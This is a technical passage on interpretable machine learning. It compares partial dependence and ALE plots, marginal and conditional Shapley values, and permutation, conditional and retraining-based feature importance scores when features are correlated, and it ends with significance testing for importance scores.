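The features are normal with means 10 and 50 and standard deviations 2 and 5. The PDP for $X_2$ is the line $210 + 0.5x_2$, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve is $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ plus a constant, so its slope rises from 0.14 at $x_2 = 40$ to 0.86 at $x_2 = 60$. With a correlation of −0.9, the slope falls as $x_2$ increases.

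The ALE curve bends because cases with different values of $X_2$ also differ in their average $X_1$. A case's prediction changes with $X_2$ at a rate of $-0.5 + 0.1X_1$. Cases with $X_2 = 40$ have an average $X_1$ of 6.4, so their average rate is 0.14. Cases with $X_2 = 60$ have an average $X_1$ of 13.6, so their average rate is 0.86. Each case's prediction is linear in $X_2$, so no case's prediction would follow the ALE curve if only its $X_2$ changed.

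Apley anticipated the problem and replied that, with a strong interaction and dependent features, it is unclear whether either curve for a single feature means much. Grömping rejects this defence because it would apply to M-plots as well, and calls ALE plots "defective". That judgement seems too harsh for flexible models. In Grömping's own simulation with a correlation of −0.9, one random forest had an almost flat PDP, while its ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range. The PDP has the simpler meaning, but it depends on predictions that may be wrong. Drawing both curves takes little work, and a large difference between them is a reason to look for an interaction or for extrapolation.

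### Curves for subgroups and pairs of features

Grömping suggests dividing the cases into groups by the correlated feature and drawing a PDP within each group, using only the values that occur in that group. If $X_1$ defines four equal groups in the example above, the true curves for $X_2$ are straight lines with slopes of 0.25, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.75. The grouped curves show that each relation is linear and that its slope depends on $X_1$, which neither the single PDP nor the ALE curve makes clear.

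Grömping used a random forest to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars and grouped the cars by horsepower, which had a correlation of 0.90 with engine displacement. Predicted miles per gallon fell as engine displacement increased, most steeply among the least powerful cars, while the curve for the most powerful fifth was quite flat.

The conditional subgroups method by Molnar and colleagues finds the groups from the data. According to *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022), feature distributions should be similar within groups and different between them. The analyst can then read each curve as an ordinary PDP for that group, and the group definitions show how the features depend on each other.

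This works only to the extent that the grouping removes the dependence. Splitting the patients into four equal groups by weight lowers the correlation between weight and waist from 0.9 to 0.37 in the two middle groups, but only to 0.71 in the lightest and heaviest. Using more groups would lower it further but leave fewer patients in each. With many dependent features, there may be no grouping that weakens the dependence enough and still leaves enough data in each group.

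Another option is to plot two dependent features together, with the prediction as a colour or a height. A two-feature PDP of $X_1X_2$ recovers the product exactly, but it also fills in the corners where there are no data. The two-feature version of ALE divides the plane into rectangular cells and uses only the cases in each cell. For each of them it computes

$$\big[\hat f(z_k, w_m) - \hat f(z_{k-1}, w_m)\big] - \big[\hat f(z_k, w_{m-1}) - \hat f(z_{k-1}, w_{m-1})\big],$$

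where $z$ and $w$ are the cell's borders for the two features and all other features stay as they were. This is how much the effect of one feature changes when the other moves across the cell. The algorithm averages the results within each cell, adds them up over the grid and removes the two single-feature curves. The plot therefore shows only the interaction, and a reader who wants the joint effect has to add the single-feature curves back. Cells without cases provide no information, so the plot should leave them blank.

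Such plots show at most two features. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) introduces a plot of how a larger group of features together affects the prediction. Molnar and colleagues caution that interpreting a group makes sense only if people can say what it stands for, such as a person's overall app usage.

### Shapley values for the same model

With Shapley values, the question of dependence arises for every coalition, meaning every set of features with known values. For a patient whose weight and waist are both 1, the model predicts 1, compared with an average prediction of 0. The table gives the expected prediction for each coalition.

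| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Weight only | 1 | 1 |
| Waist only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. The marginal method averages over the weights of all patients, and the conditional method over the weights of patients with the same waist. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives the marginal values

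$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0,$$

and the conditional values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.45.$$

Both pairs add up to 1, but the conditional method gives 45 per cent of the credit to a feature the model never uses. A model that used only the waist would get conditional values of 0.45 and 0.55, so these values barely show which of the two measurements a model relies on.

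Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. If the explanation included only the weight, its value would be 1 instead of 0.55. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) observed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received relatively less.

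They say this can help detect bias, because a lender's model may depend on a sensitive attribute through correlated features even if the lender excluded the attribute. They concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find these features.

### The dispute over which value is right

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP defined the values with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal expectations are the right ones to use, and that it is a mistake to replace them with better estimates of the conditional ones.

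Their argument separates a patient's actual waist from the number that someone enters into the model. In the real world, weight and waist may influence each other or share a cause. Inside the computer, the entries cause the output and do not affect one another. Measuring the effect of an entry therefore means setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. Janzing and colleagues write this with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. For a set $S$ of entries,

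$$E\big[\hat f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[\hat f(x_S, X_{-S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal average, which is why many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". Observing a large waist also makes a high weight more likely, so conditioning on waist mixes in the effect of weight.

The argument is convincing if the question is what the function does with its inputs, but the experiments add little to it. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and treated $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ as the correct contribution of a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones, but for a linear model the formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the choice of standard determined the result.

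The argument against marginal Shapley values is that they rely on a flexible model's predictions for unrealistic inputs, and Hooker and Mentch showed that these predictions can be far from the truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to marginal values in risk management because this reliance can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit.

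Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, considers the matter unsettled and treats the two values as answers to different questions. The conditional value is the relevant one for finding out which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, want a feature absent from the model to get zero importance, but only for explaining the fitted function, not for causal inference.

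Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and tried both kinds of Shapley value on two tasks. In the first, they used records from the lending platform LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values.

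The choice of model also made this result more likely. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The test also assumed that applicants could change one feature without changing the others, which real borrowers often can't do. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this focus on the model for separating the model from the context in which it affects people.

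For the other task, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measured in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true ones, because these values also credit the dropped genes.

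Changing the model to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and using marginal values recovered a similar number of true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. A researcher looking for candidate genes could therefore try the elastic net first. Neither approach shows which gene in a correlated group is the cause, but including the whole group in a follow-up experiment reduces the risk of missing it.

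An analyst who knows how the features influence one another has a third option. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes values that include a feature's indirect effects through other features. In the example, if the waist influenced the weight, these values would be 0.55 and 0.45, like the conditional ones. If the weight influenced the waist, or both had a common cause, they would be 1 and 0, like the marginal ones. The data on weight and waist are consistent with all three causal relationships, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose between them.

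The objection to unrealistic cases also does not apply when the analyst wants to study the model outside its data. If an engineer needs to know what a model does when one of two matching sensors fails, a conditional method would avoid the inputs that matter. A marginal method is informative here even if the model's prediction is absurd, because the deployed system would make the same prediction.

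### How a model can mislead its auditor

A model's builder could also exploit marginal methods to hide how the model treats real cases. Many of the predictions behind a marginal explanation are for artificial cases, so a builder could design a model that discriminates against real applicants but responds harmlessly to the inputs that SHAP generates. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless behaviour. A test on real applicants would not reveal that the model behaves differently on artificial cases, because the test includes none.

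This is possible because real data don't determine how a model behaves where there are no data. Two of Grömping's random forests each explained 95.3 per cent of the variance in the same data, in which the features had a correlation of −0.9. Over a full grid of feature values, including the corners that contained no data, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133. This difference was accidental, but someone building a model could create one deliberately.

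Conditional Shapley values are less vulnerable to this trick because they use realistic cases. But they share credit between a protected attribute and its correlates, so they can't show whether the model uses the attribute directly. An auditor with access to the model can also make small changes to real cases, as ALE does, and check whether the predictions change.

### Estimating conditional distributions

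Users often get whichever of the two values their software computes by default. Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, compute marginal values by default. In contrast, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes conditional values as the standard. The R package shapr offers many methods for estimating conditional values. For effect curves, the R package iml by Molnar and Schratz offers PDPs and ALE, and the package described in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (2026) adds statistical inference to ALE.

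People's preferences are a poor guide to the choice of method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated one marginal variant as the clearest, but that variant draws each unknown feature separately. This breaks even the dependence among the unknown features and produces more impossible cases than the usual marginal method.

Conditional values are harder to compute because the conditional distributions are unknown. Olsen and Christensen divide the solutions into two families. Methods in the first family sample the unknown features given the known ones and average the model's predictions. The samples can come from similar training cases, from an assumed distribution such as the normal, or from a generative model. Methods in the second family instead train a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone. In the patient example, regressing the predictions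 on the waist gives a slope of 0.9, so the coalition value for a waist of 1 is 0.9.

The number of coalitions limits both approaches. With eight features, 254 coalitions need an estimate, and with 20 features, more than a million do. Training one regression for all coalitions saves time, but separate regressions have usually been more accurate. Olsen and Christensen therefore tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which predicts from a new table without further training.

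Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN and other methods on eight normally distributed features whose true Shapley values they could compute. Methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate, as expected when the assumption is true. When they replaced the normal distribution with the skewed Burr distribution, these methods became notably less accurate. Across their simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases and slightly less accurate than the best method in the rest.

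A conditional method can return marginal Shapley values if it assumes the wrong distribution. In the earlier parabola example, $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often and $X_2 = X_1^2$. For the model $\hat f(X) = X_2$, the prediction at $(2, 4)$ is 2 above the average. Either feature alone determines this prediction, so the correct conditional values are 1 and 1. A sampler that assumes a normal distribution draws the features independently because their correlation is zero. It therefore returns the marginal values, 0 and 2, which it calculates using impossible combinations of feature values.

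More flexible samplers need more data. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) names access to the conditional distributions and sufficient data as the main obstacles. Its method generates the samples with random forests and has a setting that controls how strictly they must fit the other features. Another common approach predicts a feature from the others and shuffles the prediction errors across cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* shows that this can still create impossible values. With two features between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range. Converting the features to normal scores first, and back afterwards, kept the points within the range.

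Methods for calculating error bars for conditional Shapley values are new. Gnasso notes that neither shapr nor xplainfi, another R package, provides intervals with established coverage, and derives such intervals for a version of the Shapley value that summarises the whole dataset. In simulations with 500 cases, normally distributed features and the correct form of dependence, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 per cent of the time. If the assumed form of dependence is wrong, the interval centres on the wrong value, and more data narrow it without correcting the error.

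## Importance scores with dependent features

An importance score measures how much worse a model predicts when it lacks a feature's information. If features depend on one another, the score varies with how the analyst removes that information, because the other features still carry some of it.

Take the weight $X_1$ and waist measurement $X_2$ from the previous section, both standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. This time both affect the target, for example a rescaled blood pressure:

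$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the model has learned $X_1 + X_2$ exactly and the loss is squared error. Because the model is exact, overfitting and extrapolation cannot distort the importance scores, so any differences between the scores come only from their definitions.

### Shuffling, resampling and retraining

Permutation feature importance (PFI) replaces each patient's weight with that of another patient chosen at random. The formula for linear models gives weight a PFI of twice the variance of weight, or 2.

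Conditional feature importance (CFI) draws the new weight from the weights of patients with the same waist:

$$CFI_j = E\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

Shuffling prediction errors is one way to make such draws. The best prediction of weight from waist is $0.9X_2$. A patient with a weight of 1.2 and a waist of 1.0 has a predicted weight of 0.9 and an error of 0.3. If the shuffle replaces this error with another patient's error of −0.2, the new weight is 0.7, which is still plausible for that waist, and the model's prediction falls from 2.2 to 1.7. The errors have a variance of 0.19, so the CFI of weight is $2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$.

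CFI needs only one trained predictor, but the analyst must also model how each feature depends on all the others. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package with several ways to do this. A sampler that assumes a normal distribution is fast but works only for continuous features. Two tree-based samplers also handle categorical features, but the more flexible one is slower.

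The package's demonstration uses 5,000 simulated cases with the target $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise. $X_2$ has no effect on the target but has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. For a random forest, permutation feature importance (PFI) was 6.67 for $X_1$ and 0.15 for $X_2$, while conditional feature importance (CFI) was 3.06 and 0.004. The true function would give 8 and 0 for PFI, and 2.88 and 0 for CFI. CFI thus removed nearly all of the importance that PFI wrongly assigned to $X_2$. It also more than halved the score of $X_1$, as its definition requires.

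Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) compares the model with a second one trained without the feature:

$$LOCO_j = E\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big].$$

Without weight, the best prediction is $1.9X_2$, because a patient whose waist is larger by 1 is also heavier by 0.9 on average. The error rises only by the part of weight that waist cannot predict, so the LOCO of weight is 0.19. This is the right score for a clinic that wants to know whether it can stop weighing patients. LOCO doesn't require modelling how the features depend on each other, but it takes one more training run per feature, or several if the learning algorithm is random.

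Permute-and-relearn importance also retrains the model, but with the feature shuffled instead of deleted. The original and retrained models then predict the unshuffled cases. Both models have the same number of inputs, which Hooker and Mentch consider a fairer statistical comparison than dropping the column. With plenty of data, the retrained model learns to ignore the shuffled weights and predicts $1.9X_2$, so this score is also 0.19.

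PFI and CFI examine an existing model, so an auditor can compute them for a bank's deployed model from a set of test cases. LOCO and permute-and-relearn retrain the model, so they require the training data and the learning algorithm. Their scores describe what could be predicted rather than what one particular model does.

### Theorem 2 and a more general result

Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 2 gives the conditional and retraining scores for any linear model fitted by least squares, provided that the expected value of feature $j$ is a linear function of the other features. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the error of that linear prediction for case $i$. Summed over the cases,

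$$LOCO_j = \hat\beta_j^2\sum_i \delta_{ij}^2 + o(1), \qquad E[CFI_j] = 2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j}).$$

The $o(1)$ term comes from estimating the coefficients and becomes negligible in large samples. Dividing by the number of cases gives 0.19 and 0.38 for the example.

According to the published theorem, permute-and-relearn and a variant that resamples the feature conditionally before relearning also both equal twice LOCO. The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake, because a model retrained on an uninformative column gives it a coefficient near zero and so makes almost the same predictions as a model without the column.

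Their Theorem 1, which gave the PFI of a linear model, uses the feature's full variance, whereas Theorem 2 uses only the part that the other features cannot predict. Hooker and Mentch call the resulting loss of importance the compensation effect and note that dividing by the appropriate quantity undoes it. For weight, that quantity is the unpredictable share of the variance, 0.19, and dividing the CFI of 0.38 by it gives 2, which is the PFI. The correction is exact only for linear models, for which PFI was already reliable.

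The evidence for forests and neural networks came from simulation. Across ten datasets of 200 cases each, the conditional and retraining scores ranked the features in the same order for all three kinds of model, apart from chance variation, and all ranked the two correlated features lower than PFI did.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that the factor of 2 between CFI and LOCO does not depend on linearity. If $f$ is the true function and the loss is squared error, LOCO equals the average variance that remains in $f(X)$ when all features except $j$ are known:

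$$LOCO_j = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

CFI compares two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, and the average squared difference between them is twice their variance. With other loss functions, the two scores can differ in other ways. Du and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition of the conditional score, while Burk and colleagues do not, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing numbers from two programs.

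Both scores are zero if and only if the feature does not improve on the best possible prediction from the other features. With fitted models the equality is only approximate, because LOCO involves the excess risk of two different models.

### Two vital features that each look dispensable

Weight and waist together explain 3.8 units of the target's variance, but removing either one alone reduces the explained variance by only 0.19 units, or 5 per cent of that. A clinic that dropped every measurement with a LOCO score below 0.25 would drop both and lose all 3.8 units.

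Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores prevents this. After weight is removed, the LOCO of waist rises from 0.19 to 3.61. Burk and colleagues also describe the reverse of LOCO, which trains a model on a single feature and measures the improvement over a constant forecast. For weight, that improvement is also 3.61. Weight alone is therefore almost enough for the forecast, but it adds little to a model that already includes waist.

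The following table shows how the scores change with the correlation.

| Correlation | PFI of $X_1$ | CFI of $X_1$ | LOCO of $X_1$ | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| −0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

As a positive correlation grows, the pair becomes more important while each member's CFI and LOCO approach zero. With a correlation of −0.9, the single-feature scores are the same as with 0.9, but the pair's importance, measured by removing both features, is only 0.2 because their effects mostly cancel in real cases. An analyst who sees only the single-feature scores cannot tell these two situations apart. More generally, Hooker and Mentch note that none of the single-feature scores they discuss determines the joint importance of a pair.

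PFI can give odd values even for a perfect model. In the last row it is 2, ten times the variance that the two features explain together, because shuffling one feature ends the cancellation.

### Scoring features in groups

To compute a joint score, the analyst treats weight and waist as one unit. For grouped LOCO, the analyst removes both and retrains the model. For grouped PFI, each patient receives both measurements from the same other patient, so the two are still consistent with each other. The grouped PFI is 7.6, again twice the grouped LOCO score. If the group is independent of all the other features, shuffling it as a block creates no unrealistic cases.

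The most reliable check for compensation that Hooker and Mentch know is to remove or permute pairs of features together and then retrain the model. Ten features make 45 pairs, but the 1,821 features in the PhoneStudy, a research project on smartphone behaviour, make 1,657,110. Even single-feature LOCO would require 1,821 retrained models. Grouping the features by the behaviour they record, such as app usage, reduces this to one retrained model per group. It also gives readers a list short enough to take in, and the scores no longer depend on how many near-duplicates of each measurement the researchers computed.

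Du and colleagues scored the importance of groups of features in a study that used 611 samples and 832 features to predict whether HIV resists the antibody VRC01. The features fall into 14 groups by biological function. The three highest-scoring groups were sites that vary together with the antibody's binding footprint, sites linked to sugar molecules that affect VRC01 in particular, and the binding footprint itself. An earlier analysis with a different importance score had also found these kinds of features central. Du and colleagues treat the agreement as external validation, but both analyses used the same dataset, so the evidence is weaker than that.

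The HIV data also show a limit of grouping. Five of the groups, including the top three, are strongly correlated with one another, so removing one group and retraining could again make it look unnecessary. Grouping works best when most of the dependence is between features in the same group. A high group score also doesn't show which feature in the group matters, and when the features are near-duplicates, the data may not be enough to tell.

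### Temperature and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch compared two importance scores on public records of hourly bicycle rentals. They trained a random forest on 14 features to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals, then ranked the features by the forest's built-in permutation score and by permute-and-relearn. Many features ranked similarly under both scores, but temperature ranked high under the permutation score and low under permute-and-relearn. They warn that someone who used the permutation score to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which would have harmed the later analysis.

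Two mechanisms could produce this difference. The forest may extrapolate badly when the shuffle puts a summer temperature into a January record, which would inflate the permutation score. Or temperature may have a strong effect but rank low because the retrained forest recovers that effect from other columns, such as the "feels-like" temperature and the month. In that case, both scores are right. The comparison alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but removing all the temperature and season columns together would test the second.

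Zhu and Apley trained a neural network on data from the same source. Its ten features included the felt temperature but not the measured one. The felt temperature ranked fourth by PFI and third by their own score, which stays close to the real cases. This suggests that temperature does matter to rentals and that compensation explains at least part of its low rank after relearning. The evidence is only partial because the two studies used different models and features.

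### Three scores for a chain of causes

The choice of score can change which features count as important, as well as how important they are. Molnar and colleagues simulate data from a causal graph and show that PFI, CFI and conditional SAGE select different features. SAGE divides the total reduction in a model's error among the features, as Shapley values divide a single prediction. Conditional SAGE fills in the unknown features with values that fit the known ones.

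A small chain shows how this can happen. Rainfall $X_1$ raises a river at an upper gauge $X_2$, which raises it at a lower gauge $X_3$, and flood damage is $Y = X_3 + \varepsilon$. All three features have variance 1, and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.9. The model is imperfect and averages the two gauges:

$$\hat f(X) = 0.5X_2 + 0.5X_3.$$

| Score | Rainfall | Upper gauge | Lower gauge |
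|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| CFI | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

PFI is positive for the two gauges that the model uses. The CFI of the upper gauge is zero because it adds no information about the damage once the lower gauge is known. An auditor who relied on CFI would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the upper gauge. Conditional SAGE also assigns importance to rainfall, which the model does ignore, because someone who knows only the rainfall can estimate both gauge readings and so predict some of the damage.

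None of these scores can establish the direction of a cause, so the SAGE row is not evidence that rainfall causes floods. All nine numbers would stay the same if the lower gauge affected the upper one and the upper one affected the rainfall, because the correlations would not change.

### How much credit a correlated feature deserves

According to three recent proposals, ordinary PFI can be unreliable for flexible models with dependent features. The proposals differ on what should replace it, particularly on whether the compensation effect is a fault. In the two-feature example, their scores for weight are 0.38, 1 and 1.9.

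*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Rudin and colleagues, treats the compensation effect as part of the correct answer. It uses the conditional score as the ground truth and restricts the shuffle so that the new values fit the other features. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers their true conditional importance from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of a feature with half their coefficient. With the restricted shuffle, the estimates for the linear model and the neural network were close to these values, while those for the forest varied more.

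The strongest evidence in that paper concerns the damage from unrestricted shuffling. For the regression with pairwise products on the Boston housing data, SHAP gave the property-tax feature a value of 448 for a house whose price was 8.8 and whose predicted price was 6.0, both in thousands of dollars. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000. The problem was milder for the neural network, where the PFI for highway access was about four times its conditional score.

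The evidence for the replacement is weaker. The researchers restricted the shuffle in two ways. One method shuffled prediction errors after converting the features to normal scores, and the other used knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep a feature's dependence on the others. In theory, both methods give the same score if the assumptions hold. For the share of land zoned for large plots, the shuffled errors gave 0.72 and the knockoffs gave 54, so at least one score must be far from the true conditional score. An analyst who reports a CFI should name the sampler and, if possible, try another.

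Zhu and Apley consider the compensation effect at least as worrying as extrapolation. Suppose blood pressure also depended on an independent feature $X_3$ with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5. Its CFI would be 0.5, higher than weight's 0.38, although a one-unit change in weight changes the prediction twice as much as a one-unit change in $X_3$. Zhu and Apley add that the correlation in the training data may not last. If two features have a correlation of −0.9 now but people can later control them separately, a score near zero would hide two strong effects.

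Their alternative is the variance of a feature's accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, which adds up small changes in the prediction near real cases. In a model that sums a separate term for each feature, this is the variance of the feature's own term, so weight scores 1 whatever its correlation with waist. A single averaged curve can hide interactions, so to include them Zhu and Apley keep the small changes of individual cases separate, join them into many curves and take the variance over all of these. In the bicycle data, including interactions raised the square root of the working-day feature's score from 0.09 to 0.56, mainly because the morning and evening peaks in rentals occur only on working days.

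They tested the ALE-based score on 10,000 simulated cases in which $X_2$ and $X_3$ had a correlation of 0.9. By construction, $X_1$ and $X_2$ should tie and $X_3$ should rank below them. A neural network, boosted trees and a forest all explained about 97 per cent of the variance. PFI gave the right order for the network but ranked $X_3$ above $X_2$ for the forest. The ALE-based score was nearly the same for both models. The square roots of the scores for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ were 1.63, 1.63 and 1.14 for the network, and 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24 for the forest. On a laptop, the ALE-based score took at most about three seconds per feature, compared with ten seconds to a minute for PFI with 50 shuffles.

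This is good evidence that the ALE-based score is more stable than PFI. It is little evidence about CFI, because Zhu and Apley had judged the conditional scores inappropriate on theoretical grounds and left them out of their experiments. Like SHAP importance, the ALE-based score also does not use the target, so it cannot show whether the features a model uses help it predict.

Borgonovo, Rudin and colleagues also tried importance scores based on ALE, and one of them was far from their ground truth. That score averages the squared changes within each interval without adding them up along the curve, so its failure does not count against Zhu and Apley's version. For a linear model whose feature is uniform between 0 and 1, with $K$ equal intervals, the failed score equals $\beta^2/(2K^2)$, which shrinks as the grid becomes finer and does not depend on correlation. It would therefore not match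 a conditional ground truth even if the model were perfect.

Du and colleagues take a third position. They consider CFI and LOCO well suited to choosing features, where shared information is redundant, but not to describing which measurements carry the predictive signal. Their method, disentangled feature importance, has three steps:

1. Transform the features into new ones that are independent of each other.
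2. Compute the importance of each new feature, which is straightforward because they are independent.
3. Pass this importance back to the original features according to how strongly each of them varies with each new feature.

For normally distributed features with correlation matrix $\Sigma$ and a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, the score of feature $l$ is

$$\phi_l = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2\,\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\beta\big)_j^2.$$

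In the example, the matrix $\Sigma^{1/2}$ has 0.847 on its diagonal and 0.531 elsewhere. Each new feature has an importance of $(0.847 + 0.531)^2 = 1.9$. Since $0.847^2 + 0.531^2 = 1$, weight and waist also get 1.9 each. Together these make up the 3.8 units that the two features explain jointly. Conditional SAGE gives the same values here.

The drawback is that features with no effect of their own get credit. If the model used only weight, the scores would be about 0.6 for weight and 0.4 for waist. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, the target was $5X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The formula gives 17 for $X_1$ and 8 for $X_2$, while LOCO gives 9 and 0. Their random-forest estimates also indicated that $X_2$ was informative. They count this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to find which measurements reflect the signal, but the scores would mislead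 an auditor who wants to know what the model uses.

The scores also depend on the transformation. With two identical thermometers whose joint effect has a variance of 4, the formula above gives each of them 2. In their example of identical features, Du and colleagues instead use one new feature for the shared reading, which gives each thermometer the full 4. They say that the method defines a family of scores, and they recommend reporting the settings. The transformation is also hard to estimate when there are many features and few cases.

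Much of this dispute disappears once the analyst states what the score is for. A clinic deciding whether to stop taking a measurement needs to know about the compensation effect, but the effect misleads someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to weight.

| Question | Score | Value for weight | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much worse would this model predict if the scale gave random readings? | PFI | 2 | The model and repeated shuffles |
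| Does this model use information in weight that waist lacks? | CFI | 0.38 | The model and a sampler for each feature given the others |
| Could the clinic stop weighing patients and train a new model? | LOCO or permute-and-relearn | 0.19 | One more trained model per feature |
| Could it stop taking both measurements? | Grouped LOCO | 3.8 for the pair | One more trained model per group |
| How well would weight predict by itself? | A model trained on weight alone | 3.61 | One small model per feature |
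| How strongly do predictions vary with weight near real cases? | ALE-based importance | 1 | Two predictions per case and feature |
| How much of the shared signal can be assigned to weight? | Disentangled importance or conditional SAGE | 1.9 | A transformation to independent features, or conditional samplers |

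## Correcting for the number of features tested

Useless features can get positive importance scores by chance, so an analyst can use a significance test to decide which scores to take seriously. The null hypothesis is that the feature's true importance is zero. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst working at the 0.05 level calls a feature important when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If the null hypothesis is true, that finding is a false positive.

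Molnar and colleagues give the example of 50 useless features. The calculation that gave 64 per cent for 20 independent tests then gives a probability of at least one false positive of

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{50} \approx 0.923.$$

On average there are $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ false positives. This average is the same for dependent tests, but the 92.3 per cent probability of at least one false positive assumes that the tests are independent. If the 50 features were copies of one another, they would all pass or fail together, and that probability would be 5 per cent.

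Searching for interactions multiplies the tests. Fifty features form $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1225$ pairs, so an analyst who tests every pair at the 0.05 level should expect about 61 false positives even if no two features interact. (Brain researchers once found "activity" in a dead salmon in the same way.)

The chance that a finding is false can be much higher than its p-value, although people often treat the two as the same. Suppose we test 1,000 features at a threshold of 0.05, and only 10 of them matter. If the test detects each of those 80 per cent of the time, then on average 8 real features and 49.5 useless ones pass, so about 86 per cent of the findings are false.

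### From an importance score to a p-value

To compute a p-value, the analyst has to know how high a useless feature can score by chance. Altmann and Tolosi (2010), in *Permutation importance*, find this out by training models on data in which no feature can help. Their test, called PIMP, works as follows:

1. Train the model on the real data and record every feature's importance.
2. Shuffle the target across the cases and leave the table of features as it is.
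3. Train a new model on the shuffled target and record the importances again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 100, to get a set of chance scores for each feature.
5. Fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to each feature's chance scores. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives to a score at least as high as the real one.

If none of the three distributions fits, the p-value is the share of chance scores that exceed the real score. PIMP shuffles the target and retrains the model, so the features keep their relations to one another during training. PFI instead shuffles a feature and keeps the same model.

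Altmann and Tolosi designed the test for the impurity-based scores of random forests, which favour features with many distinct values. Such a feature also scores higher by chance, so this bias doesn't lower its p-value. They simulated 31 useless categorical features with 2 to 32 categories. The impurity scores rose with the number of categories, but the p-values showed no such trend.

The test also helps when correlated features share importance. In another simulation, with 100 cases and 500 features, a group of up to 50 correlated features carried information about the target. As the group grew, each member's impurity score fell towards zero, but the p-values remained significant even for a group of 50.

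This result also shows a limit of PIMP. Shuffling the target removes its relation to all the features at once, so a small p-value means only that the feature scored higher than it would if nothing predicted the target. A feature can get a small p-value because it is correlated with a useful one. Testing whether it adds information beyond the other features requires knockoffs or a test of conditional independence.

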